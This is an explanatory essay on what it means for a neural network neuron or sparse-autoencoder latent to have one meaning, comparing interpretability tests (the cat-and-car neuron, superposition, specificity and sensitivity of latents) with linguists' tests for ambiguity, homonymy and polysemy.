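# What it should mean for a neural network feature to have one meaning

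## Neurons, features and the idea of a single meaning

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network. Much of the work consists of finding parts of a network that stand for something, such as a curve, a dog's head or the colour blue. Researchers call such a part monosemantic when it has one meaning and polysemantic when it has several. They prefer monosemantic parts because, once each part has one meaning, a person can hope to read the connections between parts as steps in a procedure. It is less clear what counts as "one meaning". Some researchers look at the inputs that activate a part, some ask whether a short description fits it, some study the geometry of the network's activity, and some change the part and observe the effect on the output. These tests can give different results for the same part.

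### Neurons, layers and directions

A neural network is a calculation made of many similar steps, called neurons. A neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight (a number adjusted during training), adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer after the first takes the previous layer's activations as input. In an image classifier, the first layer takes in pixels, and the last gives a score to each possible label.

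If a layer has 500 neurons, its state on any one input is a list of 500 activations, or equivalently a point in a 500-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, say two parts of neuron 12 to one part of neuron 80. Like a neuron, a direction has an activation, which is how far the layer's state extends along it. A single neuron is also a direction, one whose mixture contains only that neuron. In this report, "unit" means any neuron or direction that someone proposes as having a meaning.

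### The cat-and-car neuron

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One of its neurons, unit 55 in the layer mixed4e, has become the standard example of a neuron with several meanings. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) looked at photographs from the dataset that activate it. They also generated images by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the neuron's activation, with an extra term that pushed the images to differ from one another. The results showed cats and foxes, but also cars. The article lists the neuron among those that represent "strange mixtures of ideas".

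In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) returned to the same neuron and reported that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They rejected the explanation that it detects something cats and cars have in common, because the images built to activate the neuron show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no property that all of these share.

Built images are good evidence about what drives the neuron, because every detail in them is there because it raised the activation, whereas a road or a windowsill in a photograph may just happen to be in the scene. They are weaker evidence that nothing unites the cases. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) admitted that they could not entirely rule out a deep commonality between a cat's paw and the front of a car, and argued that unrelated meanings were the simpler explanation.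 A reader's comment under the forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* shows how the simpler explanation might be wrong. Suppose a researcher who knows little thermodynamics studies a direction that tracks the entropy of a gas. It rises both when the gas warms up and when two separate gases mix. The researcher would call the direction polysemantic, but a physicist studying the same network would not.

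Another neuron in InceptionV1 poses the opposite problem. The network has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right. Over three layers the pathways inhibit each other, and then both feed neurons that respond to a dog head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases", and its structure is an "or". Yet in their glossary they treat the dog-head neuron as a genuine feature with several facets and reserve "polysemantic" for neurons like the cat-and-car neuron. Both neurons respond to more than one kind of picture, but two views of a dog's head seem related and a cat and a car do not. The classification therefore depends on a judgement of relatedness that cannot be derived from the weights or the images.

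### Where the words come from

The idea that one neuron might serve several purposes is older than the word "polysemantic". In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) trace it to early work on neural networks, including a 1981 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, and note that neuroscientists call the same phenomenon in brains mixed selectivity. The earliest mention they found in machine learning was a 2016 paper by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune on "multifaceted" neurons, which respond to many different types of input. Black and colleagues use "polysemantic" more narrowly, for neurons that respond to many *unrelated* types. *Zoom In* used "pure" as the opposite of "polysemantic". By 2022 Elhage, Hume and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition*, were using "monosemantic" for neurons that respond to one thing. Linguists, by contrast, use "polysemy"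 when one word has several *related* meanings.

Polysemantic neurons are common, especially in language models. Black and colleagues show one in GPT2-Medium that reacts to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions. Such neurons make a network harder to understand. Olah and colleagues explain that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, that single connection is in effect 25 connections, which nobody can examine individually.

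### Superposition

*Zoom In* describes another part of InceptionV1 that gives a clue to why training would produce such neurons. The layer mixed4c contains a car detector, which responds to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. The next layer has no dedicated car detector. Instead, the car information is spread across a number of neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs because each activates a different combination of these neurons and the two seldom appear together. Sharing neurons in this way leaves more of them free for other tasks.

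A layer can store more features (here, units that stand for something) than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Black and colleagues give a small invented example. Neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. When both are active, a car neuron in the next layer can add their signals and cross its threshold, while the neurons for the other meanings stay below theirs. The overlap also causes interference, in which each feature that is present makes some others look slightly present too.

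Superposition was a conjecture until *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and colleagues, demonstrated it in very small networks. One of these had to compress five quantities into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When trained on data where all five were usually present, it represented only the two most important, but when each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it represented all five, with some interference between them.

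Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is only one possible explanation for it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that a layer may give every feature its own non-overlapping direction and still have polysemantic neurons, if those directions don't line up with individual neurons. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give the example of a language model with one neuron, which can only be on or off. Each text contains exactly one of four equally common things, A, B, C or D, and each thing calls for a different next word. If the neuron comes on only for A, the model predicts perfectly on A and otherwise has to guess among three words, so its average loss, the penalty for poor predictions, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron comes on for both A and B, the model always guesses between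 two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, although the model has nothing in superposition.

Later layers of InceptionV1 can separate the car and dog signals again, but no state of the one-neuron model distinguishes A from B. One could say that the model's neuron has two meanings, or equally that it has a single meaning, "A or B", and that nothing in the model means A.

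### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the main cause, then single neurons are the wrong units, and researchers should look for the overlapping directions instead. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model, with learned sets of 512 to 131,072 entries. Each entry is called a latent and has its own activation and direction.

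The first half of an SAE, the encoder, computes how active each latent is:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of the layer's activations on one input, with one number per neuron. The matrix $W_e$ holds the encoder's weights, one row for each latent. The lists $\mathbf{b}_d$ and $\mathbf{b}_e$ are biases, constants that training adjusts along with the weights. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers by zero, and the subscript $i$ picks out the $i$-th entry of the result. So $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of latent $i$, and it is either zero or positive. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the layer's activations from these numbers:

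$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, with length one, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $\mathbf{x}$. Training lowers the sum of an error term and a penalty:

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The error term rewards accurate copying. The penalty, with strength $\lambda$, pushes most latents to zero on any given input, which is what "sparse" means.

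A latent therefore has an input side and an output side. Row $i$ of $W_e$, with the biases, determines which inputs switch the latent on, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is what the latent contributes once it is on. A description that fits one side may not fit the other. The training objective doesn't include what a latent means or how the first network's later layers use the activations. Bricken and colleagues consider the second omission an advantage because they can use downstream effects as an independent check on the latents. They concluded that latents are more monosemantic than neurons, but an SAE does not guarantee this, so researchers have to test for it after training.

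### Vehicle and content

Most of the literature calls latents and meaningful neurons "features", but the word can mean either something in the network or a property of the data. *Zoom In* uses both senses. In the sentence "Features are connected by weights", features are inside the network. When the same essay denies that the cat-and-car neuron is looking for "some subtle shared feature", the feature is something in the pictures. Later work still uses both senses. Shi and colleagues first describe features as properties of data, such as being written in French, and then speak separately of the directions that carry them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, define a feature as a geometric structure in the network's activation space.

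In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, Iwan Williams (2024) traced the confusion to a distinction that philosophers of mind routinely make. Every representation has a vehicle, which is the internal state that represents something, and a content, which is what that state represents. With a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. It is tidier to use "feature" only for the vehicle, meaning a unit that someone takes to stand for something, and "content" for what it stands for.

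A monosemantic unit, then, is a vehicle with one content, though other vehicles may have the same content. Barez and colleagues mention a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, and warn that the same model may contain other structures that are also involved in refusal. The direction might have a single content without being the only thing in the model that has it.

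Vehicles are easy to count, since unit 55 is one neuron by construction. Contents are harder to count, because a careless definition makes every unit monosemantic. In *Toy Models*, Elhage and colleagues considered letting a unit stand for any function of the input. Under that definition, the cat-and-car neuron has exactly one content, which is whatever activates it. They were unhappy with this because cat and car seem to be two things, and cat plus car a mixture of them. Restricting contents to what people can understand also seemed wrong to them, since a model that predicts how proteins fold might pick up a chemical structure that no chemist yet understands. They settled for properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This definition is slightly circular, as they acknowledged, and it also makes the meaning of a unit in one network depend on what would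 happen in a larger one.

The question of what gives a vehicle its content underlies the counting problem. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask what makes a vehicle represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. It might be the vehicle's relation to inputs, outputs, training examples or other vehicles. Someone who looks to inputs may well count differently from someone who looks to outputs.

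### Four notions of one meaning

Interpretability research contains at least four ideas of what it is for a unit to have one meaning:

- One coherent set of inputs: the inputs that strongly activate the unit belong together as one kind of thing.
- One human description: a short phrase in ordinary words lets a person predict when the unit is active.
- One direction: the unit lines up with a single direction along which the network stores a content, and is not a blend of several.
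- One causal role: an intervention, which means setting the unit's activation by hand, changes what the network does in one consistent way.

The cat-and-car neuron has several meanings if we judge by its inputs, but it is hard to say how many. There are two if we count cats and cars, or three if we count cat faces, cat legs and car fronts. The foxes reported in 2017 may be a fourth.

"Cat or front of a car" is a short description, and a person given it could presumably predict the neuron's activation fairly well. The neuron therefore seems to pass a test based on short, predictive descriptions. Excluding it would require forbidding the word "or", but a blanket ban would also rule out "dog head facing left or right", which is a good description of the dog-head neuron.

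Every neuron is a direction, so the neuron automatically passes a weak version of the test. The stricter version is whether InceptionV1 stores cats and cars along separate directions that each partly involve unit 55. Pictures of what excites unit 55 cannot settle this, so one has to examine the rest of the layer.

The causal question requires a different experiment: raising the neuron's activation while the network processes an image of an empty beach, and seeing which labels' scores rise. The scores for cats and cars might both rise. Or neither might rise unless other cat or car neurons are also active, as one would expect from the shared-wheel example of Black and colleagues. If, hypothetically, later layers used unit 55 only to lower the score for birds, the neuron would have a single causal role even though it responds to two unrelated kinds of input.

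Some definitions already combine these ideas. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if two distinct concepts each activate it strongly and interventions on it influence the behaviour associated with both. Showing that a neuron responds strongly to pictures of both cats and cars would therefore establish only the first condition. Shi and colleagues point out that a network need not use a feature that people can describe well. Bricken and colleagues ask that researchers be able to interpret both when a latent is active and what it does downstream, and that the two interpretations be consistent, which would be unnecessary to require if they always agreed.

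## How linguists tell one word meaning from several

Linguists face the same problem when they count the meanings of a word. "Bank" seems to have two meanings and "aunt" only one, even though an aunt can be a mother's sister or a father's sister. To explain this difference, linguists distinguish several ways in which one word can apply to different things, and they have developed tests for telling these apart. The tests work on easy words but fail on harder ones, often for reasons that would also make it hard to count the meanings of a neuron.

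### Homonymy, polysemy, sense generality and vagueness

Homonymy occurs when one word form has unrelated meanings. "Bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, and knowing one meaning doesn't help a learner work out the other.

A word is polysemous when it has several related meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) explains the standard example, "healthy", which comes from Aristotle. A healthy person has good health, a healthy diet promotes it, and healthy urine is a sign of it. The meanings that apply to diets and urine depend on the one that applies to people. Because the meanings are still different, "dogs are healthy pets" can mean either that dogs are seldom ill or that they improve their owners' health.

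A word has sense generality when its one meaning leaves some detail open. "Aunt" means a sister of either parent, so "mother's sister" and "father's sister" are not separate meanings of the word. Similarly, "human" has one meaning that covers both light and heavy people.

A word is vague when it has borderline cases. "Tall" has one meaning, but some men are neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. "Aunt" is not vague about the side of the family, since a father's sister and a mother's sister are equally clear cases. "Tall" is also context sensitive, because the height it requires depends on the comparison. A man may be tall for a jockey and short for a philosopher. "I" is context sensitive too, since it refers to a different person whenever the speaker changes, without acquiring a new meaning.

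Homonymy and polysemy differ only in whether the meanings are related, and linguists have no agreed way of deciding that. Liu (2025), in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, describes three criteria. One is whether speakers feel a connection, but speakers differ. Another is shared origin, but this would make the textbook homonym "bank" polysemous, because its two meanings are etymologically related (Liebesman and Magidor 2022, *Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication*). The third is how people process the word. In experiments, accessing one meaning of a homonym makes the others harder to access, while accessing one sense of a polysemous word often makes the others easier to access. Distantly related senses, including many metaphorical ones, behave like the meanings of homonyms, so this criterion would reclassify as homonyms many words that linguists have traditionally called polysemous.

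The vocabulary is also unsettled. Many cognitive linguists use "vagueness" to mean sense generality. It is clearer to keep "vagueness" for unclear boundaries and use "ambiguity" for both homonymy and polysemy.

### The tests

*Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them* (Zwicky and Sadock, 1975) is the classic discussion of the tests linguists were using and where they went wrong. It starts with a bad argument used by both philosophers and linguists, that a sentence is ambiguous because it fits distinguishable situations and can be paraphrased to match each one. An ambiguous sentence must fit distinguishable situations, but so do sentences with a single general meaning. For example, "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State" is not ambiguous, even though the sister may be older or younger than the speaker, and newly appointed or long in office. "They saw her duck" is ambiguous because "duck"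 can mean a bird or a movement.

Adding words to a sentence also fails to show whether a word is ambiguous or just general, because the longer sentence fits fewer situations either way. The added words select a meaning if the word is ambiguous and supply a missing detail if it is general. For example, "She wore a white sweater" excludes coloured sweaters, but nobody concludes that "sweater" has a white meaning and a coloured one.

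Conjunction reduction is a better test. The linguist joins two sentences so that the suspect word occurs only once. "The colours are light" and "The feathers are light" are both normal, but "The colours and the feathers are light" sounds like a feeble joke, because "light" has to mean both "not dark" and "not heavy". Linguists call this effect zeugma and treat it as evidence of two meanings. Most people hear no zeugma in "Toronto and numbers and triadic relations exist", but the philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought it as poor a joke to say that prime numbers and navies both exist as to say that the tide and hopes are both rising. Other philosophers have scorned Ryle's intuition, but the test depends on such intuitions, so it cannot settle a dispute about them.

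Zwicky and Sadock make the reasoning more exact by counting readings. "Morton tossed down his lunch" can mean that Morton ate the food quickly or that he threw it to the ground. If "tossed down" had one general meaning that covered both, "Morton and Oliver tossed down their lunches" would have 2 × 2 = 4 readings. Speakers find only two, one in which both men ate and one in which both threw. The "crossed" readings, in which one man ate and the other threw, are missing, which shows that the phrase is ambiguous. By contrast, "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State and a prominent composer" allows all four combinations, since she may have become each one recently or long ago. The sentence is therefore general about how long each has been true.

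In ellipsis tests, which rely on the same principle, a phrase such as "so did" replaces the repeated words. Geeraerts, in *Sense individuation*, illustrates them with "port". "At midnight the ship passed the port, and so did the bartender" cannot mean that the ship sailed past the harbour while the bartender handed someone the wine, except as a pun. "Vintage Noval is a port, and so is blended Sandeman" is normal. "Port" is therefore ambiguous between harbours and wine, but has one general meaning that covers both vintage and blended wine.

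In the contradiction test, a speaker applies a word to something and denies it of the same thing in one sentence. If the sentence can be true, the word has more than one meaning. "That bank isn't a bank" is awkward but could be true of a riverside. "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" is a contradiction, even if the speaker explains that she is an aunt on the father's side.

Aristotle suggested looking for a single definition that covers every use of a word, and counting several meanings only if there is none. By this test "uncle" has one meaning, since every uncle is the brother of a parent, but "bank" has more than one. The test works only if it excludes two sorts of definition. One sort joins separate meanings with "or", as in "financial institution or river side". The other is so broad that it fits almost anything, such as defining "port" as "thing", which covers both the harbour and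 the wine. Geeraerts excludes this second sort by requiring a definition to distinguish the word from others that are not its synonyms. The number of meanings a word has therefore depends on how strict one is about definitions.

The philosopher Saul Kripke proposed testing whether a word has several meanings by checking whether other languages use a separate word for each. English uses "bank" for both a riverside and a financial institution by accident. Unrelated languages are unlikely to repeat the accident, so they should have separate words. But it would be surprising to find a language with two verbs for every action, one for doing it on purpose and one for doing it by accident. To Kripke, this suggests that the English verbs have one meaning each. He wanted philosophers to assume one meaning by default, and called it "the lazy man's approach" to rescue a theory by claiming that an inconvenient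 word had a special sense.

Kripke's test provides only weak evidence in either direction. Croatian has different words for a father's brother and a mother's brother, and Mandarin has different words for the two grandmothers, but the English words "uncle" and "grandmother" are general, not ambiguous. A language may have words for details that another language leaves open. A word may also have several meanings even if no language has separate words for them. Satta argues in *A Linguistic Grounding for a Polysemy Theory of ‘Knows’* that when no language makes the distinction, we can reasonably infer that the word is not a homonym, but not that it isn't polysemous. Whatever led English speakers to extend a word from one meaning to a related one may have led speakers of other languages to do the same.

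### Overlapping meanings and false alarms

"Dog" can mean any member of the species or only a male. These meanings overlap, because the second adds a detail to the first. The contradiction test detects both meanings. "That dog isn't a dog; it's a bitch" makes sense, whereas "That lion isn't a lion; it's a lioness" does not, although both animals are female.

Tests based on crossed readings cannot show that "dog" has two meanings, one for the species and one for its males. Take the sentence "I saw a dog, and so did Harold". If "dog" is ambiguous, the sentence should have no crossed reading, in which the speaker saw a male and Harold saw a dog of either sex. To find out whether speakers have this reading, a linguist needs a situation in which it is true and the uncrossed readings are false. No such situation exists, because whenever the crossed reading is true, both people saw a member of the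 species, so the sentence is also true with the broad meaning in both halves. Zwicky and Sadock conclude that for overlapping meanings like these, the test will always suggest a single general meaning, whether or not that is correct.

The same tests also give false positives. "Grobman is a real genius" can be sincere or sarcastic, but "Grobman is a real genius, and so is Chomsky" cannot be sarcastic about Grobman and sincere about Chomsky. If that missing reading proved ambiguity, "genius" would have a second meaning, roughly "complete idiot". The problem is worse with metaphor. Someone who has "jumped into a pit of alligators" may have started a risky project, and because there is no limit to a sentence's metaphorical uses, the test would give every sentence infinitely many meanings.

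Zwicky and Sadock suggest writing the sentence out in full as a control. "Stan croaked, and then Ollie croaked" can, with a suitable story, mean that Stan imitated a frog and Ollie died. Since this crossed reading is available when the word is repeated, its absence from the shortened sentence would be due to the word's two meanings. With sarcasm and metaphor, repeating the words does not restore the crossed reading. Zwicky and Sadock's explanation is that listeners expect a speaker who has stopped being literal to continue that way for a while. If so, the reading is missing because of how people converse, not because of the word itself.

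Small changes in phrasing can remove zeugma too. "Judy's dissertation is thought provoking and yellowed with age" is odd, presumably because "thought provoking" describes the argument and "yellowed with age" describes the paper. "Judy's dissertation is still thought provoking although yellowed with age" is normal, even though the meaning of "dissertation" hasn't changed.

### The book on the shelf

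"The book on the shelf is a bestseller" is an everyday sentence. Yet the thing on the shelf is a single copy, and nobody buys a single copy in large numbers. What sells in large numbers is the text. Philosophers use the term copredication for sentences like this, which describe one thing in two ways that no one thing seems able to satisfy. Viebahn (2018), in *Ambiguity and Zeugma*, argues that ambiguous words do not reliably produce zeugma, so a sentence that sounds normal is no real evidence that a word has one meaning. Applied to the book, an argument of this kind goes as follows:

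1. "Book" has two related senses, the physical copy and the text.
2. "On the shelf" requires the first sense and "bestseller" requires the second, so the sentence uses both at once.
3. The sentence sounds perfectly normal.
4. A polysemous word can therefore have two senses at once without any oddness, and the test fails for polysemy.

If the argument is sound, the test fails where philosophers most want to use it. They want to know whether "cause", "know" or "pain" has several senses. Those senses, if they exist, are closely related, unlike the senses of "bank", which people can tell apart without a test.

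Liebesman and Magidor accept the third premise and are willing to grant the first, but they deny that the second is merely an observation. They offer for comparison "The book is sad and fascinating", which also sounds normal. Nobody treats that sentence as a counterexample, because a text can be both sad and fascinating. A sentence can test for two senses only if it forces the word to have both. Whether "on the shelf" and "bestseller" force "book" to have two senses depends on a theory of copredication.

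They describe two theories in which "book" needs only one sense. In their own theory, properties can apply in more ways than philosophers have assumed. Being on the shelf can be true of a text as well as of a copy, though in a different way, so "book" may refer to the text throughout. The linguist Matthew Gotham holds instead that "book" refers to a composite object made up of a copy and a text. The composite is on the shelf because the copy is, and it is a bestseller because the text is. Under either theory, the sentence uses "book" in only one sense, so the conclusion does not follow.

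Other theories support the second premise. Marina Ortega-Andrés and Agustín Vicente propose that some senses are so closely connected that activating one leaves the other available, in which case the test does fail. Liu points out that this does not easily explain why "The school caught fire when celebrating students' graduation" is acceptable but "The school caught fire when visiting the museum" is odd, since both seem to combine the building with the people in it. Collins (2023) proposes instead that copredication is zeugma that listeners fail to notice. If Collins is right, the fact that a sentence sounds normal is not good evidence that it contains no zeugma.

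Liebesman and Magidor's reply saves less of the test than one might expect. They concede that a normal-sounding sentence shows at most that the word has one sense *in that sentence*, and it may have another elsewhere. Suppose the only books on the shelf are three copies of *War and Peace*. "Exactly one book is on the shelf" is then true if the speaker is counting texts and false if the speaker is counting copies, which suggests that "book" has two readings. An odd-sounding sentence is better evidence that a word has more than one sense. "The book on the shelf is red and was printed in millions of copies" sounds wrong, although each half is fine separately. But sentences can sound odd for other reasons. "*War and Peace* is well written, and so is my last e-mail" is strange, but surely not because "well written" is ambiguous.

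Viebahn and his critics therefore agree that passing the conjunction test does not prove that a word has only one sense. The critics' defence also makes the test less useful, because to know whether a sentence is a fair test, one must already know which sense each description requires, and that is close to what the test was supposed to reveal.

### Different tests, different counts

Geeraerts thinks the problem goes beyond a few bad cases. He sorts the tests into three kinds. Logical tests, such as the contradiction test, check whether the word can be both clearly true and clearly false of the same thing. Linguistic tests, such as ellipsis, check which combinations of words sound acceptable. Definitional tests involve finding the smallest set of definitions that covers everything the word applies to.

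These tests can give different counts for the same word. By the logical test, "dog" has two meanings, because speakers can use it for the whole species or only for males, so "Lady is a dog, but not a dog" can be true of a female. By the definitional test it has one, because the definition of the species already covers the males. Both results come from applying the tests correctly.

Geeraerts also argues that the same kind of test can give different results in different contexts. The linguist George Lakoff held that "hit" has an intentional and an unintentional sense, since "John hit the wall and so did Fred" sounds wrong if only one of them meant to. The linguists Catlin and Catlin replied that the sentence sounds natural if John stumbles into the wall and Fred then imitates him as a joke. "The newspaper has decided to change its size" also sounds natural, although "the newspaper" refers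 to the management and "its" refers to the printed paper.

Geeraerts takes the most damaging example from Alan Cruse. People can like blondes and racehorses, racehorses and fast cars, cars and elegant clothes, elegant clothes and expensive aftershave, aftershave and vintage port, or port and marshmallows. None of these pairs sounds odd, but "John likes blondes and marshmallows" does. If an acceptable pair showed that "like" had the same sense for both items, the sense would have to be the same all along the chain, and the last sentence should be acceptable too. If the odd sentence shows that there are two senses, the sense must change somewhere along the chain, but no pair shows where. Cruse concluded that it makes no sense to ask how many senses "like" has.

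The distinctions may still be useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the tests work well in clear cases, and in disputed cases a careful person runs several, though they may not settle the question. "Bank" still has more than one sense and "aunt" only one, however we classify "like." But Cruse's chain does show that some words may have no definite number of senses, which could easily lead to the view that senses exist only relative to a purpose.

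Geeraerts raises the possibility that the kinds of test measure different things. Meaning might still be one phenomenon, just as physicists treat light as one phenomenon even though it behaves as particles in some experiments and as waves in others. Or the idea that meaning is one phenomenon might be mistaken, like biologists' former belief in a single "vital force". He leaves the question open.

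### From words to units

In interpretability, Olah and colleagues use "polysemantic" for what a linguist would call homonymous. A reader who knows "polysemy" from linguistics would expect a polysemantic neuron to resemble "healthy", which has related meanings. But the standard example, the cat-and-car neuron, resembles "bank", which has unrelated ones.

A linguist can treat "bank" as two words that happen to look alike, but a single neuron can't be counted as two neurons. Homonymy in a neuron therefore has to mean that one neuron has several unrelated meanings.

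Units with related contents need a different name, and we could call them "polysemous". Suppose a latent in a language model is active both when a text mentions live chickens and when it mentions chicken as food, and later layers use the two contents for different predictions. Calling the latent polysemantic would group it with the cat-and-car neuron, whose contents are unrelated, while calling it monosemantic would hide that it has two contents.

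A unit with one broad content, by contrast, could be called general. The dog-head neuron in InceptionV1 is a good candidate. The description "dog's head" covers heads facing either way without using "or" and without being so broad that it fits everything. Earlier layers detect the two directions separately, but a distinction in one part of a network does not show that a unit elsewhere has two contents. Zwicky and Sadock make a similar argument about English, which has many pairs such as "king" and "queen". These pairs do not show that "goose" is ambiguous between males and females. Olah and colleagues call both the dog-head neuron and the cat-and-car neuron "multifaceted", so that term does not distinguish the general unit from the homonymous one.

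Features can also be vague, as words can. When Olah and colleagues rotated images that activated a curve detector, its activation declined gradually while the detector for the next orientation became active. Curves at in-between angles are borderline cases, which make the limits of the detector's meaning vague but don't give it a second meaning.

Some of these tests are easier to apply to neural networks than others. Aristotle's search for a covering definition works much as it does for words, and the definition still must not join unrelated cases with "or" or be so broad that it is empty. Kripke's comparison of languages resembles the proposal by Elhage and colleagues to count a property as a content if a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron to it. But a larger network might have separate neurons for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and the smaller network's neuron could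 still be general, just as English "uncle" is general even though Croatian has separate words for different kinds of uncle. The conjunction and ellipsis tests depend on what sounds odd to a speaker, so a network version would have to replace that judgement with some effect on the network's behaviour.

The warning about the Ruritanian minister may be the most useful idea to borrow from linguistics. Researchers often sort the inputs that activate a neuron into groups and count the groups. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which neurons of a small language model seemed to respond to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. We can't tell from that number alone how many contents the neurons have, because the patterns might be unrelated, related, or different cases of one general content, just as a minister's sister can be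 older or younger.

Meanings are even harder to count from inputs when they overlap. Suppose one unit stood for both "dog" and "greyhound", and another only for "dog". Every greyhound is a dog, so the two units could be active on exactly the same pictures.

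## One meaning as one coherent set of inputs

The simplest way to find out what a unit stands for is to collect the inputs that activate it and look for what they have in common. By this standard, a unit has one meaning if those inputs are all the same kind of thing. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of data points, such as all photographs of dogs. Interpreting a unit then means finding a concept whose set matches the set of data points that activate the unit. The two sets differ if the unit is active on inputs outside the concept or inactive on inputs inside it.

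### Specificity and sensitivity

Bricken and colleagues use the words "specificity" and "sensitivity" for these two kinds of match. A unit is specific to a content if the content is usually present when the unit is active. It is sensitive to a content if it is usually active when the content is present. As probabilities:

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{content present} \mid \text{unit active}), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = P(\text{unit active} \mid \text{content present})$$

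Statisticians would call the first quantity precision. In medicine, "specificity" means the chance that a test comes out negative when the condition is absent, and it can differ greatly from precision when the content is rare. Suppose Arabic makes up 0.13 per cent of a model's training text and a unit is silent on 99 per cent of everything else. Its specificity for Arabic is then 99 per cent, but even if it never missed any Arabic, only about 12 per cent of its activations would be on Arabic.

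Whether a unit has one meaning depends on its specificity. The small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied has a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. This neuron would still be polysemantic if it responded to every Korean sentence, whereas a unit that responded to half of all Korean sentences and nothing else would not be. Bricken and colleagues treat specificity as more important for ruling out polysemanticity than responding to every input of a given kind.

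Low sensitivity raises a different doubt, about whether the researcher has identified the right content. A latent labelled "harmful requests" that fails to activate on many harmful requests may stand for something narrower. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found low sensitivity even in some latents that did very well on a standard test of interpretability. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 snippets of text that activated it, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the latent. They didn't give the model a written description of the latent, because a bad description could have lowered the score. They tested 1,347 of these high-scoring latents from an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Google's small model Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including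 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

The new texts might have been poor imitations of the originals, so Tian and colleagues asked people to compare the two without knowing which were which. The raters judged 79 per cent of the texts that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent of additional real examples. People could rarely see what separated the texts that activated a latent from those that did not. One known cause of these failures to activate is that a specialised latent takes over from a general one, so that a "mathematics" latent stays off whenever an "algebra" latent is on. The general latent still responds to one kind of thing, but "mathematics" is not quite the right name for it.

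### The Arabic-script latent

Bricken and colleagues tested specificity most thoroughly on a latent that responds to Arabic script, from an SAE with 4,096 latents. Arabic suited this test because a computer can recognise its characters, so nobody had to judge by eye whether a text contained it. For each token (a word or piece of a word that a language model reads as one unit), they estimated how much more probable the text was if it came from Arabic script than from the training data in general.

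Arabic made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens that activated the latent. This share was 25 per cent when the latent was barely active and 98 per cent when its activation was above 5.

The latent's sensitivity was lower. In a sample of texts, it did not activate on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", Arabic for "the", and a second latent specific to Arabic script was active on exactly those five. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent's activation and the computer's Arabic score was 0.74, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation reflects both specificity and sensitivity.

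The same method gave a correlation of 0.8 for a latent that responds to DNA sequences but only 0.38 for one that responds to base64, a way of writing computer files as ordinary letters and digits. The researchers attribute the low base64 correlation mostly to their test, which also accepted other kinds of code for which the SAE had a separate latent. The DNA test wrongly rejected sequences with spaces in them, to which the latent correctly responded. A measurement of specificity can therefore be wrong because the test for the content is wrong, and most contents have no simple test. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they picked these latents because they were easy to check, and that they could not have written a similar test for text about fantasy games, for example.

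### Human ratings

For more typical latents, they relied on a person's judgement. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored 412 sets of examples from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Each set came from a different part of a unit's activation range, from barely active to the maximum. Jermyn first formed an interpretation of the unit and then awarded up to 14 points:

| What the rater judged | Maximum points |
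|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 3 |
| Fit between the interpretation and the activating tokens | 5 |
| Fit between the interpretation and the tokens the unit makes more likely | 3 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 3 |

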